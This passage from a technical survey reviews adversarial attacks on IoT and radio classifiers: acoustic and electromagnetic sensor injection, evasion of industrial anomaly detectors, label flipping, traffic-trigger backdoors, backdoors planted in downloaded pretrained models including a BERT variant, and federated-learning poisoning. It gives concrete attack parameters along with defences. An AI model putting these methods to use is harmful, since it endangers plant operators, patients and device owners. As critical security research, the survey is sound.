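In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) tested adversarial training as a defence for a classifier that distinguishes two LoRa devices. An FGSM perturbation with half the signal's power succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time before the training and 0.3 per cent after it.

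That result is too good to trust, because the defended classifier was wrong on about 4 per cent of unaltered signals, so the attack made it more accurate. This is a known problem with training against FGSM. The attack uses the true label to calculate each perturbation, so the classifier can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. PGD, or a perturbation from another model, would be a better test. Sagduyu and Erpek acknowledge that their defence may not work against other attacks. Feng and Sehatbakhsh criticise research on both attacks and defences for testing mostly in simulation.

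Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*, address the influence of the surroundings instead. Each LoRa device sends two packets in quick succession, one at 50 milliwatts and one at 10. The receiver divides the first spectrogram by the second:

$$\frac{S_{\text{high}}}{S_{\text{low}}} = \frac{H\,F_{\text{high}}(X)}{H\,F_{\text{low}}(X)} = \frac{F_{\text{high}}(X)}{F_{\text{low}}(X)}$$

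$X$ is the ideal signal, $F$ is the amplifier's effect at each power level, and $H$ is the effect of the radio path. $H$ cancels in the ratio of the two signals as long as the path doesn't change between the two packets. For example, if the path halves both signals, their ratio stays the same. A perfect amplifier would give the same ratio in every device, and the deviations from that ratio form the fingerprint.

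The classifier learned these ratios in a chamber without reflections, then trained again on 200 samples per device from the place of use. It identified 20 devices of the same model with 99.4 per cent accuracy indoors and 98.2 per cent outdoors, at a distance of more than 100 metres. When five rogue devices used legitimate names, it scored a randomly chosen genuine packet higher than a rogue one about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 94 per cent for a conventional classifier.

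The rogue devices claimed false names but transmitted with their own hardware flaws, so the test doesn't cover forged fingerprints. The forged Bluetooth signals imitate the flaws of the oscillator and mixer but not those of the amplifier, which suggests that an attacker would need a new method to defeat this defence. Such a method is physically possible, because a good software-defined radio can also imitate an amplifier's distortion.

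The second round of training can also be attacked. If a rogue device sends packets under a legitimate device's name during that round, the classifier learns the wrong fingerprint. (Attackers can also corrupt training data to plant a backdoor in a radio classifier.) To detect the substitution, Yang and colleagues train another classifier from scratch on the new samples alone. The classifier first trained in the chamber is more confident than the new one on genuine samples but less confident on a rogue's, because it retains some of what it learned from the real device. This check detected more than 90 per cent of such attacks with 200 samples per device, but it requires recording every device in a controlled setting before installation. The researchers spent an hour on each device in the chamber, which is a long time for a manufacturer of cheap sensors.

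## False readings and classifiers that rely on sensors

A network can correctly identify a sensor by its traffic, timing or radio signal and still receive false readings from it. A classifier on a server or on the sensor node itself may use those readings to determine who is holding a phone, whether a patient needs help or whether a pump is failing.

An attacker can alter a reading at several points on its way to the classifier. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a study of medical devices, describes attackers who intercept unencrypted messages, take over a hospital gateway or impersonate a wearable sensor over Bluetooth. They may want to keep a patient's readings below the alarm level, or to cause so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the monitor. An attacker can also disturb the sensor itself with sound, light or electromagnetic interference. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the value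 is already false when the device encrypts it.

Physical laws limit which false readings are believable. Suppose a pump adds 10 litres of water a second to a closed tank with a base of 2 square metres. The level must rise by 5 millimetres a second, so an attacker who reports a steady level also has to falsify the flow meter's reading. In practice, a check that compares the two readings must allow for leaks and measurement errors, which an attacker can exploit. If the check tolerates a discrepancy of half a litre a second and uses only the current rate, the reported level can drift 90 centimetres from the true one within an hour.

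### Changing motion data in software

The simplest experiments alter recorded readings just before they reach the classifier. Benegui and Ionescu (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, attacked classifiers that recognise a phone's user from how the phone moves when tapped. The data came from 50 people, who each tapped 200 times. For every tap, the accelerometer and gyroscope recorded movement along three axes for 1.5 seconds, about 100 times a second.

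Benegui and Ionescu trained four convolutional networks with 4, 6, 9 and 12 layers. They attacked each network in turn, then tested the altered samples on the other three and on a weighted vote of all four. The table shows how often the classifications were wrong.

| Attack | Attacked network | Other three networks | Vote of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4–8% | – | 2% |
| FGSM | 99.5–100% | 12–25% | 9–16% |
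| DeepFool | 100% | 5–9% | 3% |
| Boundary Attack | almost 100% | 26–83% | 25–66% |
| JSMA | 100% | 31–93% | 48–87% |

The near-perfect rates against the attacked network are to be expected, because this version of FGSM increases the change until the network makes a mistake. The results on the other networks are more useful, because a real attacker would probably have to work with a surrogate. DeepFool's samples, which only just cross one network's decision boundary, hardly affected the others. JSMA samples made on the 12-layer network misled the other three 84 to 93 per cent of the time. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2021 attack using a generative adversarial network that did more damage than FGSM, DeepFool or Boundary Attack.

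A phone's sensors probably could not produce the altered samples. The networks take a greyscale image that repeats each of the six signals several times. The attacks change individual pixels, and Benegui and Ionescu describe no step that keeps the copies of a reading equal. If the copies differ, no sensor output could have produced the image.

The experiment also counts an attack as successful if the classifier picks any wrong user. That is enough to lock the owner out, but a thief needs the classifier to pick the owner. If the classifier's errors were spread evenly over the other 49 users, about 2 per cent of the errors would land on the owner.

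### Moving an accelerometer with sound

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device speeds up or tilts, the mass shifts and changes an electrical signal, which the sensor amplifies, filters and samples. Sound also pushes on the mass, and a loud tone at the mass's resonant frequency, where small pushes build up, can shake it enough to produce a false reading.

Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, tested this on 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They hung a speaker 10 centimetres above each sensor and played tones at about 110 decibels. With a tone of frequency $F$ and a sensor that takes $F_s$ samples a second, the reading at sample $k$ is

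$$\hat{s}_k = s_k + A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi F k}{F_s} + \phi\right)$$

where $s_k$ is the true acceleration, $A$ the strength of the disturbance and $\phi$ its phase. The filter should remove the second term, because the tone vibrates far faster than the movements the sensor is meant to measure. In 15 of the 20 models, enough of it got through to make the readings fluctuate.

An attacker can turn these fluctuations into a steady false value by choosing $F$ as a whole multiple of $F_s$. Trippel and colleagues give the example of a sensor that resonates at 3,280 hertz and takes 150 samples a second. A tone of 3,300 hertz is close enough to shake the mass, and it completes exactly 22 cycles between samples. Every sample therefore falls at the same point in the wave and is wrong by the same amount, $A\cos\phi$. The attacker can then shape the false signal by varying the tone's loudness or phase.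 Trippel and colleagues made the sensors' output trace the word "WALNUT".

With the digital sensors, this control lasted only a second or two because their sampling times were slightly irregular. A different flaw, in 13 models, gave control for as long as the tone played. The shaking exceeded the range of the amplifier, which cut off the peaks on one side more than on the other. This left a constant offset that the filter couldn't remove. At least one of the flaws was present in 17 of the 20 models.

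Two complete products were also vulnerable. A Fitbit fitness tracker counted 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes without moving, and playing a music file through a phone's own speaker controlled a toy car that the user steers by tilting the phone. The two units tested of each sensor model responded to the same frequencies, so an attacker can buy the same model and prepare the attack on it.

Trippel and colleagues suggest two changes to sampling, which a manufacturer could deliver as a software update if the device controls when it samples. One adds a random delay before each sample, so that the errors vary and largely cancel in a moving average. The other averages two samples taken half a cycle apart, or 0.15 milliseconds for a 3,300-hertz tone. The tone pushes the two readings in opposite directions by equal amounts, while real movement hardly changes in so short a time. Neither method removes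 the amplifier's offset; doing so requires better hardware or sound-absorbing foam.

### Reaching a classifier through its sensor

Trippel and colleagues controlled sensor readings but did not try to mislead a trained classifier. Misleading one is harder because a speaker can't produce an arbitrary perturbation. FGSM may require a different change to each of the roughly 900 values that describe one tap on a phone, while a single tone adds one wave, and only to the axes that resonate with it.

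In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on sensors, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that neural networks often tolerate noisy or partial corruption. For example, commands played to a microphone as ultrasound don't easily pass a system that verifies the speaker's voice. Attackers can respond with an ordinary evasion attack limited to perturbations that their equipment can induce in the sensor.

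Range also limits these attacks. According to Xiao and colleagues, researchers have disturbed motion and similar sensors with sound from at most 7.7 metres away. Lasers have injected commands into microphones from 25 metres away by making the membrane vibrate, but the beam must stay on target. Electromagnetic attacks through the air mostly work within a metre and often need bulky equipment.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, used electromagnetic interference against face recognition on an unmodified Samsung phone. They held a copper loop around the front camera, within 3 centimetres of the phone, and fed the loop a signal of about 11.5 megahertz, which added faint coloured lines to the picture. They filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, with and without the interference, and gave the videos to seven face-matching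 systems.

The interference raised the false non-match rate, the share of genuine matches that a system rejects, to as much as 100 per cent. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not tune the signal to any of the systems, so an attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier. They estimate that cheaper versions of their equipment would cost about $400, including the phone.

They compare the experiment to an attacker trying to get into somebody's phone, but a higher false non-match rate makes the phone reject its owner more often, not admit an attacker. The result is more relevant to a person who wants to pass a security camera unrecognised. That person would have to place the loop almost against the camera beforehand. Covering the lens would be easier, but also easier to notice.

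Other recent tests fall between attacking a sensor and attacking a classifier. In *False Reality* (2025), an ultrasonic speaker about 50 centimetres from a virtual-reality controller diverted a robot arm that the controller was steering. This worked in all 15 trials and moved the arm off course by an average of 63 centimetres. The same paper attacked a neural network that reconstructs a user's posture, but only by adding artificial vibrations to recorded data. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an attack that combines sound with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead an object detector. The patch has no effect until the sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser, so testing the camera without the sound would not reveal the attack.

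Physical attacks can also fail completely. *A-Live* (2026) presents a classifier that uses a phone's motion sensors to check whether a live person is holding the phone. A programmable motorised platform that imitated human hand movements never passed as a person. An attacker who could adjust the motor in response to the classifier's output might do better.

### What eight sensors out of twenty can do

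Many systems combine the readings of several sensors, a process called data fusion. Suppose that 20 thermometers in a machine room all read 60 °C and that an alarm sounds when their average exceeds 70 °C. To raise the average of $n$ sensors by $D$ degrees, an attacker who controls $m$ of them must raise each by

$$\frac{nD}{m}$$

An attacker who controls 8 of the 20 sensors must raise each reading by slightly more than $20 \times 10 / 8 = 25$ degrees, to just over 85 °C, to cause a false alarm. The attacker can also suppress a real alarm. If the room heats up to 75 °C, the average stays below 70 °C as long as the eight sensors each report less than 62.5 °C.

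The median is much harder to shift. When 20 readings are sorted by size, it is the mean of the 10th and 11th. Eight false readings at the top occupy places 13 to 20, so the 10th and 11th are still genuine. The attacker can push the median towards the highest genuine reading but never beyond it, even by reporting 1,000 °C. The table shows what each controlled sensor must report to set off the alarm.

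| Sensors controlled | Alarm uses the average | Alarm uses the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 260 °C | impossible |
| 4 | above 110 °C | impossible |
| 8 | above 85 °C | impossible |
| 10 | above 80 °C | above 80 °C |
| 11 | above 78.2 °C | above 70 °C |

The median also ignores real events that affect fewer than half of the sensors. If a fire heats eight thermometers to 90 °C while the other twelve stay at 60 °C, the average rises to 72 °C and sets off the alarm, but the median remains at 60 °C. Any rule that disregards eight readings when they are false must also disregard the same readings when they are true. An operator could use a separate median for each part of the room, but an attacker would then need fewer sensors to control one of those medians.

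The attacker's task is much easier when the true readings are already close to the threshold. At an average of 69 °C, the eight sensors' readings need to shift by only 2.5 degrees each. *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that relies on choosing the right moment. In the simulation, 20 devices report to a fusion centre, where a support vector machine makes a yes-or-no decision. The attacker controls some of the devices and sees the centre's past decisions, but not how it makes them. A neural network learns to predict those decisions from the controlled devices' readings alone, and the attacker sends false readings only in selected rounds.

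With 8 of the 20 devices, the attack reversed the centre's decision in 83 per cent of the rounds in which the attacker chose to act. If the attacker acted in one round out of ten, about 8 per cent of all decisions would change. The success rate also depends on the confidence threshold that determines when to attack, and fell from 83 per cent at a threshold of 0.70 to 72 per cent at 0.75. The paper's account of this threshold is contradictory, because the attacker is supposed to act both when the neural network is unsure and when its confidence is above the threshold.

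The readings were random numbers drawn from bell curves, so they didn't have to obey any physical law. A linear support vector machine compares a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold, so it has the same weakness as the average. Luo and colleagues did not test a defence. A median, or a limit on how much any one reading can count, would be an obvious one to try.

Neither remedy helps if the attacker can reach most of the sensors at once. Twenty accelerometers of the same model would probably respond to the same tone, so a mixture of models is safer. Xiao and colleagues warn that interference sent along a shared power cable can affect every sensor on it. They also describe fusion methods that give the most weight to whichever sensor currently seems most reliable. Such methods can let an attacker control the result through that sensor alone.

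### Hiding damage at a water plant

The sensors in an industrial plant measure different quantities, so a detector can't simply take their median. It can learn how they normally vary together. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked detectors based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal operation, it reproduces normal combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector measures the average squared error over all $n$ readings,

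$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a reading and $\hat{x}_i$ the network's version of it. The detector raises an alarm if the error stays too high over a short period.

In these tests, somebody has already tampered with the pumps or valves, and the attacker falsifies sensor readings to hide it. Erba and colleagues compared three methods. A replay attack sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values within its normal range, keeps any that reduce the error, and repeats. A black-box attacker has no access to the detector but trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to make suspicious readings look normal.

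The table gives the detector's recall, the share of time steps during the tampering that it flags. One dataset comes from a simulated water network with 43 readings and the other from a real test plant with 82. The attacker controls either every reading or only those that pass through one of the plant's control computers.

| Method | Simulated, all readings | Simulated, one computer | Real plant, all readings | Real plant, one computer |
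|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| White-box search | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Black-box autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

If the attacker controls every reading, replay works at least as well as the other methods and requires no knowledge of the detector. If the attacker controls only some readings, replay can fail, because a replayed tank level may not match the current flow. The white-box search avoids such contradictions, and in the real plant's data it reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 with control of only 4 of the 82 sensors. The black-box attacker in the table can read all the sensors even when controlling only some. An attacker who could read only the controlled sensors did somewhat worse, reducing the detector's recall to 0.39 in the simulation and 0.45 in the real plant.

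How well replay works seems to depend on which sensors the attacker controls as well as how many. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay makes detection easier unless the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the readings, but this doesn't hold for all their results. In the simulated network, replaying the readings from one computer reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.36, almost as much as the other methods did.

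At a recall of 0.12, the detector still flags about 144 of the 1,200 time steps if the tampering lasts 20 minutes and the plant reports every second. An operator who investigated every alarm would probably discover the tampering, but one used to frequent false alarms might not.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live at the test plant while they manipulated its equipment in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the white-box or the black-box method was used to conceal them. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of false readings, which was fast enough for a live attack. But the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled all the sensors, in which case a simple replay also works, and they simulated the changed values instead of intercepting the plant's messages.

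Authenticating every sensor's messages would prevent this kind of attack between the sensor and the detector, though it would add costs in plants with decades-old equipment. It would not stop someone from disturbing the sensor itself.

### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Small manufacturing differences give sensors fingerprints, much as they do for processors and their clocks. A simple model of a reading is

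$$r = (1+g)\,s + b + \eta$$

where $s$ is the true value, $g$ an error in the sensor's sensitivity, $b$ a constant offset and $\eta$ random noise. Two accelerometers lying still on the same table should both measure gravity as 9.81 metres per second squared, but one might average 9.84 and the other 9.78. A classifier can use these averages, along with the strength and frequencies of the noise, to distinguish the two units.

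Each pixel in a camera is slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours. In a single photograph, the scene and random noise largely hide this pattern. Removing the scenes from 100 photographs and averaging what remains reduces the random noise to a tenth and leaves the fixed pattern. To isolate a sensor's noise in a working plant, the defender must predict the true value from a model of the process and subtract it from the reading. *Time Constant* (2024) extends fingerprinting to actuators, such as valves and motors, identifying them by how they and the process respond to a change.

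There is much less evidence about forging these fingerprints than about forging radio ones. In principle, an attacker with enough recordings can estimate $g$ and $b$ as the defender does, then apply them to false readings and add noise of the right strength. Someone with many photographs from a camera can likewise extract its pattern and add it to a picture from another camera. As with processor timings, replaying a recording may be enough, unless the defender keeps old data and notices that the noise repeats exactly. The fingerprint also changes with temperature and age, and a classifier that tolerates these changes will also tolerate some errors in a forgery.

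Even an unforgeable fingerprint would not show that a reading is true. When a loud tone shakes an accelerometer, the false reading comes from the genuine sensor, with its usual sensitivity and offset. Xiao and colleagues mention a stronger use of manufacturing differences, in which an image sensor encrypts what it captures using the individual properties of its light-detecting transistors. This lets a receiver check that a picture is authentic and original, but the interference that Fitzsimmons and Czajka used could still distort the picture before the sensor encrypts it.

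## Poisoning the data that IoT classifiers learn from

An attacker who alters a device's traffic or readings while a classifier is learning from them can change the classifier itself. The resulting mistakes last until the operator finds the bad data and retrains the classifier.

### Why training data is exposed

A classifier for a home or factory often has to learn from that site's own live traffic, because every site has a different mix of devices. The operator can rarely be sure that all of those devices are clean during the recording. Labels are also harder to check than they are for photographs, because a row of packet counts looks much the same whether or not malware sent some of the packets.

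In *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues consider the danger of poisoning greatest where users supply the data or crowd workers label it. They also describe a poisoning attack that needs no computer access. In this attack, a factory manager releases chemicals near the government's air sensors on days when the factory's emissions are low, so the data no longer link bad air to the factory.

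Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. *IoT Sentinel* (2016) points out that a single neural network for all device types needs full retraining when a new type appears, and firmware updates can force retraining too. *IoT Sentinel* uses a separate classifier for each type, which should also confine most of the damage from one device's poisoned data to one classifier.

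### Flipping labels

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes labels in the training data, for example from "malicious" to "normal", without changing the features. The attacker needs access to the labels, which an insider or someone who has tampered with the labelling software might have.

Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, tested this on Bot-IoT, a collection of simulated IoT traffic. They trained a support vector machine to separate attacks from normal traffic and flipped up to half of the labels. In one version they picked records at random, and in the other, those closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Precision in the table is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm.

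| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Half, at random | 44.1% | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| Half, nearest the boundary | 61.0% | 62.1% | 91.3% |

When half of the labels are wrong at random, the scores must collapse because the labels carry no information about the true classes. At lower rates, the scores rose and fell erratically. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that serious harm requires a large amount of manipulation, which statistical checks could detect.

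The scores are doubtful. Only 477 of the 3.67 million records are normal, so accuracy and recall should be almost equal if measured against the true labels. They differ by 17 and 30 percentage points in the two poisoned cases, which suggests that the researchers scored the classifier against flipped labels. The paper also gives the accuracy without poisoning as 85.9 per cent in another table.

Because of the same imbalance, flipping a small share of labels can leave the normal class made up mostly of attacks. The training set has about 2.9 million records, of which 370 are normal. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels at random would label about 147,000 attacks "normal", roughly 400 times the number of genuine normal records.

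Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested evasion by using FGSM on neural networks trained on correct labels. They scaled the features to between −1 and 1 and raised $\varepsilon$ as far as 1, which lets each feature move by half its range. The accuracy of a two-label network fell from 99.6 per cent to 76.8 per cent under the untargeted attack and 92.7 per cent under the targeted one. The accuracy of a five-label network fell from 95.6 per cent to 14.1 per cent under the untargeted attack and 42.1 per cent under the targeted one. Most of the five-label network's drop under the untargeted attack occurred by $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but some of those errors only confused one kind of attack with another, which would still raise an alarm.

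The two-label network's starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labelled every test record "attack" would have been 99.99 per cent accurate. Like most FGSM tests on traffic, this one altered only feature vectors.

More recent work suggests that the type of classifier matters. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared four poisoning methods on three IoT datasets. Label flipping did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40 per cent. Logistic regression and neural networks were affected most, while random forests and boosted trees held up better. A random forest has some protection because its trees learn from different samples of the data, so scattered errors partly cancel when the trees vote. Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the labels they flipped, so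 the 40 per cent can't be compared with other results.

### Classifiers that keep learning

Some classifiers update with every new record, which avoids retraining but leaves no time to inspect the data. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned five such classifiers with a stream of IoT traffic. The table shows the accuracy of four of them.

| Classifier | No poisoning | 40% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
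|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |

The 40 per cent attack seems not to affect the Hoeffding Tree, a single decision tree that grows as data arrive, apparently because the tree had learned nothing useful. Its precision and recall are exactly what a classifier would get by always giving the more common label. The two classifiers whose scores fell most are both ensembles of trees, so the advantage that Wulnye and colleagues found for ensembles may not extend to continuous learning.

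As a defence, Nwokoye and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training that adds a second, poisoned copy of each record. This cut the accuracy of Streaming Random Patches from 93.6 to 11.2 per cent when there was no attack, but raised it from 5.5 to 90.6 per cent when every label was flipped. The accuracy probably rose because flipping a flipped label restores the correct one. An operator couldn't rely on that, because a real attacker would seldom flip every label.

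### A trigger hidden in ordinary traffic

Label flipping makes a classifier less accurate overall, which an operator may notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the classifier works normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a traffic classifier without changing labels. The attacker controls one device and, while the operator is collecting training data, makes it send short bursts of extra packets among its normal traffic. The operator correctly labels this traffic "benign", and the classifier learns to associate the bursts with benign traffic. Later, the attacker adds the same bursts to malicious traffic so that the classifier will label it benign.

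The bursts change the running statistics that the detector calculates from packets, such as the mean and spread of their sizes, without the attacker editing a feature vector. Chathoth and Lee also gave the extra packets plausible sequence numbers, so that Wireshark, a common tool for inspecting traffic, showed no warnings.

On traffic from nine IoT devices, a backdoor planted by poisoning 2 per cent of the training data let 92 to 98 per cent of malicious samples from three kinds of attack pass as benign. Label flipping required changing 15 to 40 per cent of the labels for the same attacks, though it aimed for complete success and did not need a trigger in the traffic afterwards. The backdoor worked on only 39 per cent of samples from Mirai, a family of IoT malware, perhaps because the poisoned device contributed few packets to that dataset. In a separate test with 10 per cent of the data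 poisoned, accuracy on traffic without the trigger was at least 99 per cent.

This result casts doubt on the common reassurances that poisoning needs access to labels and that an attacker can't control features computed by someone else's gateway. Chathoth and Lee inserted the bursts into recorded traffic instead of sending them from a device, but the trigger only adds packets, so a device could probably send it more easily than most of the perturbations that FGSM produces.

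### A backdoor in a downloaded radio model

An operator can also introduce a backdoor by downloading a tampered model. Training a large neural network is expensive, so many developers download one that has already learned general patterns and add a small classifier of their own. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who tampers with such a network and republishes it as an improved version.

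The attacker has no data from the victim's devices and uses unlabelled recordings of other radios. A tenth of these receive one of eight triggers, each a short stretch of weak random noise. The attacker then retrains the original network $f_\theta$ into a tampered one, $f_{\theta'}$, by minimising

$$\sum_{x \in D_c} \left\|f_{\theta'}(x) - f_\theta(x)\right\|^2 + \sum_{x \in D_p} \left\|f_{\theta'}(x + t_j) - e_j\right\|^2$$

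The first sum keeps the network's output on the clean recordings $D_c$ close to the original. The second pushes its output on the poisoned recordings $D_p$, with trigger $t_j$ added, towards a preset value $e_j$. The preset values are far apart so that the victim's classifier is likely to assign them to different devices.

The table gives the results for one of the networks, a version of the language model BERT adapted to radio signals.

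| Dataset | Devices | Clean accuracy, original network | Clean accuracy, tampered network | Triggered signals misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 92.6% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 94.4% | 94.9% | 96.8% |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 84.5% |
| The researchers' own (LoRa) | 10 | 63.6% | 69.6% | 90.5% |

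A developer who tested the tampered network on clean signals would have little reason to reject it. Retraining part of the network on clean data mostly failed to remove the backdoor. The triggers lowered the original network's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, so the tampering caused most of the errors.

The last column counts any wrong answer, and the attacker can't choose in advance which device a trigger will make the classifier report. Across the networks, the eight triggers produced between two and eight different device labels, so an impostor with time to experiment might find a useful one.

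Zhao and colleagues added the triggers to recorded signals, but a transmitted trigger would also have to survive the radio path. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) presents what it calls the first physical backdoor of this kind, but it tested the attack in simulation, on a classifier that identifies how a signal is encoded rather than which device sent it. A radio classifier can also develop a similar weakness without poisoning. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* found that an intruder could exploit a classifier's consistent errors to gain access.

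### How gateways learn together

One home produces too little traffic to train a good detector quickly, particularly for simple sensors. Homes could pool their traffic, but owners may not want to share data that reveals their daily habits. Federated learning lets many homes train a classifier together while each keeps its own data.

A central server, the aggregator, begins by sending the same model to every gateway. Each gateway trains it for a while on traffic from its own devices and returns the new parameters. The aggregator averages them and sends out the result, and the cycle repeats. If gateway $i$ has $n_i$ training records and returns parameters $W_i$, the new shared model is

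$$G = \frac{\sum_i n_i W_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The aggregator never sees the traffic, so it can't check whether an update comes from unpoisoned data. If it relies on the gateways to report $n_i$, a malicious gateway can also gain influence by reporting more data than it has.

### One malicious update among eight

A gateway under an attacker's control can send any numbers it likes. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) gives a formula for reversing the average. If $f$ of $K$ gateways are malicious and each multiplies its update by $\alpha$, the average changes sign when

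$$\frac{K - f + \alpha f}{K} = -1$$

With one malicious gateway among eight, $\alpha$ is −15. Suppose the seven honest gateways compute changes to one parameter of 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.24, which average 0.20. The malicious gateway takes a typical change of 0.20, multiplies it by −15 and sends −3.00. The plain average of all eight changes is then $(1.40 - 3.00)/8 = -0.20$, so one gateway has reversed the group's update to that parameter.

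| How the aggregator combines the eight changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.20 |
| Average after clipping each change to at most 0.25 in size | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.195 |

Clipping limits how far any one update can move the model. The aggregator usually clips the length of the whole update, not each parameter. The malicious gateway can still move the model in the wrong direction, but little farther than an honest one could. If the aggregator takes the median instead, the size of the outlier doesn't affect the result.

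*Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2021) compared such rules on a classifier that recognises four Raspberry Pi models by how long they take to run a function. Five simulated organisations shared 55 boards. Without an attack, federated training was about as accurate as central training, with 17 errors against 15 in about 550,000 samples. Under label flipping, the median and Zeno worked best, but both did much worse once more than half of the participants were fully malicious.

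A median can also discard honest information, so the shared model may never learn to recognise a camera found in only one home in ten.

Stronger attacks can defeat robust rules with far fewer malicious participants. *XFED* (2026) tested one such rule, SignGuard, on shopping data. The paper's measure of harm rose from 22 to 73 as the share of malicious participants grew from 5 to 20 per cent.

Another option is to combine finished classifiers by voting. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) gave three participants 100 decision trees each, and one participant flipped up to 60 per cent of its labels. The combined forest stayed above 99.9 per cent accuracy because the other two participants' 200 trees outvoted the attacker's 100. The attacker's own forest fell to 84.3 per cent, a drop that a server with trusted test data could notice. Muallem and colleagues used data from general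 network traffic, not IoT devices, and did not test averaging. Trusted test data would probably not expose a backdoor, since a backdoored model does well on clean inputs.

### Poisoning through the devices alone

Gateways are better protected than the plugs and cameras behind them. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers an attacker who controls only devices. The attack targets DÏoT, a federated system that learns each device type's normal packet sequences and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them.

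The infected devices mix a little malicious traffic into their normal traffic. The honest gateway uses it as training data, and the shared model gradually learns to accept it. The amount has to stay small because the gateway excludes traffic that the current model flags as suspicious. In tests on five device types, the system detected the injected traffic only when it reached an average of about 37 per cent of the volume of benign traffic.

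The main experiment simulated 100 gateways with data from a Netatmo device. When 20 of them had infected devices, and the malicious traffic at those gateways equalled 35 per cent of the benign traffic, the final model accepted all of the attacker's malicious traffic and classified all benign traffic correctly. If every gateway had the same amount of benign data, the malicious traffic made up about 6.5 per cent of the total.

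Those two figures don't prove that the backdoor was selective, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100 per cent on both. A fuller test would check whether the poisoned model still caught other kinds of attack. The attack also requires infected devices in many homes. In a service with 100,000 gateways, 20 per cent would be 20,000 homes.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried two defences. In one, the aggregator sorted the updates into two groups by their distance from one another and discarded the smaller group. With infected devices behind 25 of the 100 gateways, this defence worked when malicious traffic reached 30 per cent of the benign volume. At 20 per cent, the poisoned updates resembled benign ones, and the backdoor succeeded completely after three rounds.

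The other defence clipped large updates and added random noise to the average. The backdoor still succeeded completely after four rounds, and the strongest noise reduced accuracy on benign traffic to 94.2 per cent. Clipping works well against the gateway that multiplies its update by −15, but here honest gateways computed every update normally, so few were large enough to clip.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest filtering the training data at the gateway. A Manufacturer Usage Description profile could help, because it comes from the manufacturer and poisoned traffic can't change it. Mirai scans addresses across the internet that no plug's profile would list. A strict profile should also block the trigger packets in Chathoth and Lee's attack, which go to a destination the attacker chooses.

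## What limited processing power, memory and battery change

A smart plug has too little computing power to train a neural network, and a battery-powered sensor can't transmit all day. Neither limit rules out an attack, because most of the computing can happen off the device.

### Where each computation runs

In most of the systems described so far, the classifier runs on a gateway or server, and the attacker can prepare perturbations on a rented computer. For an attack with $N$ altered inputs, the total cost is

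$$C = P + N(g + d)$$

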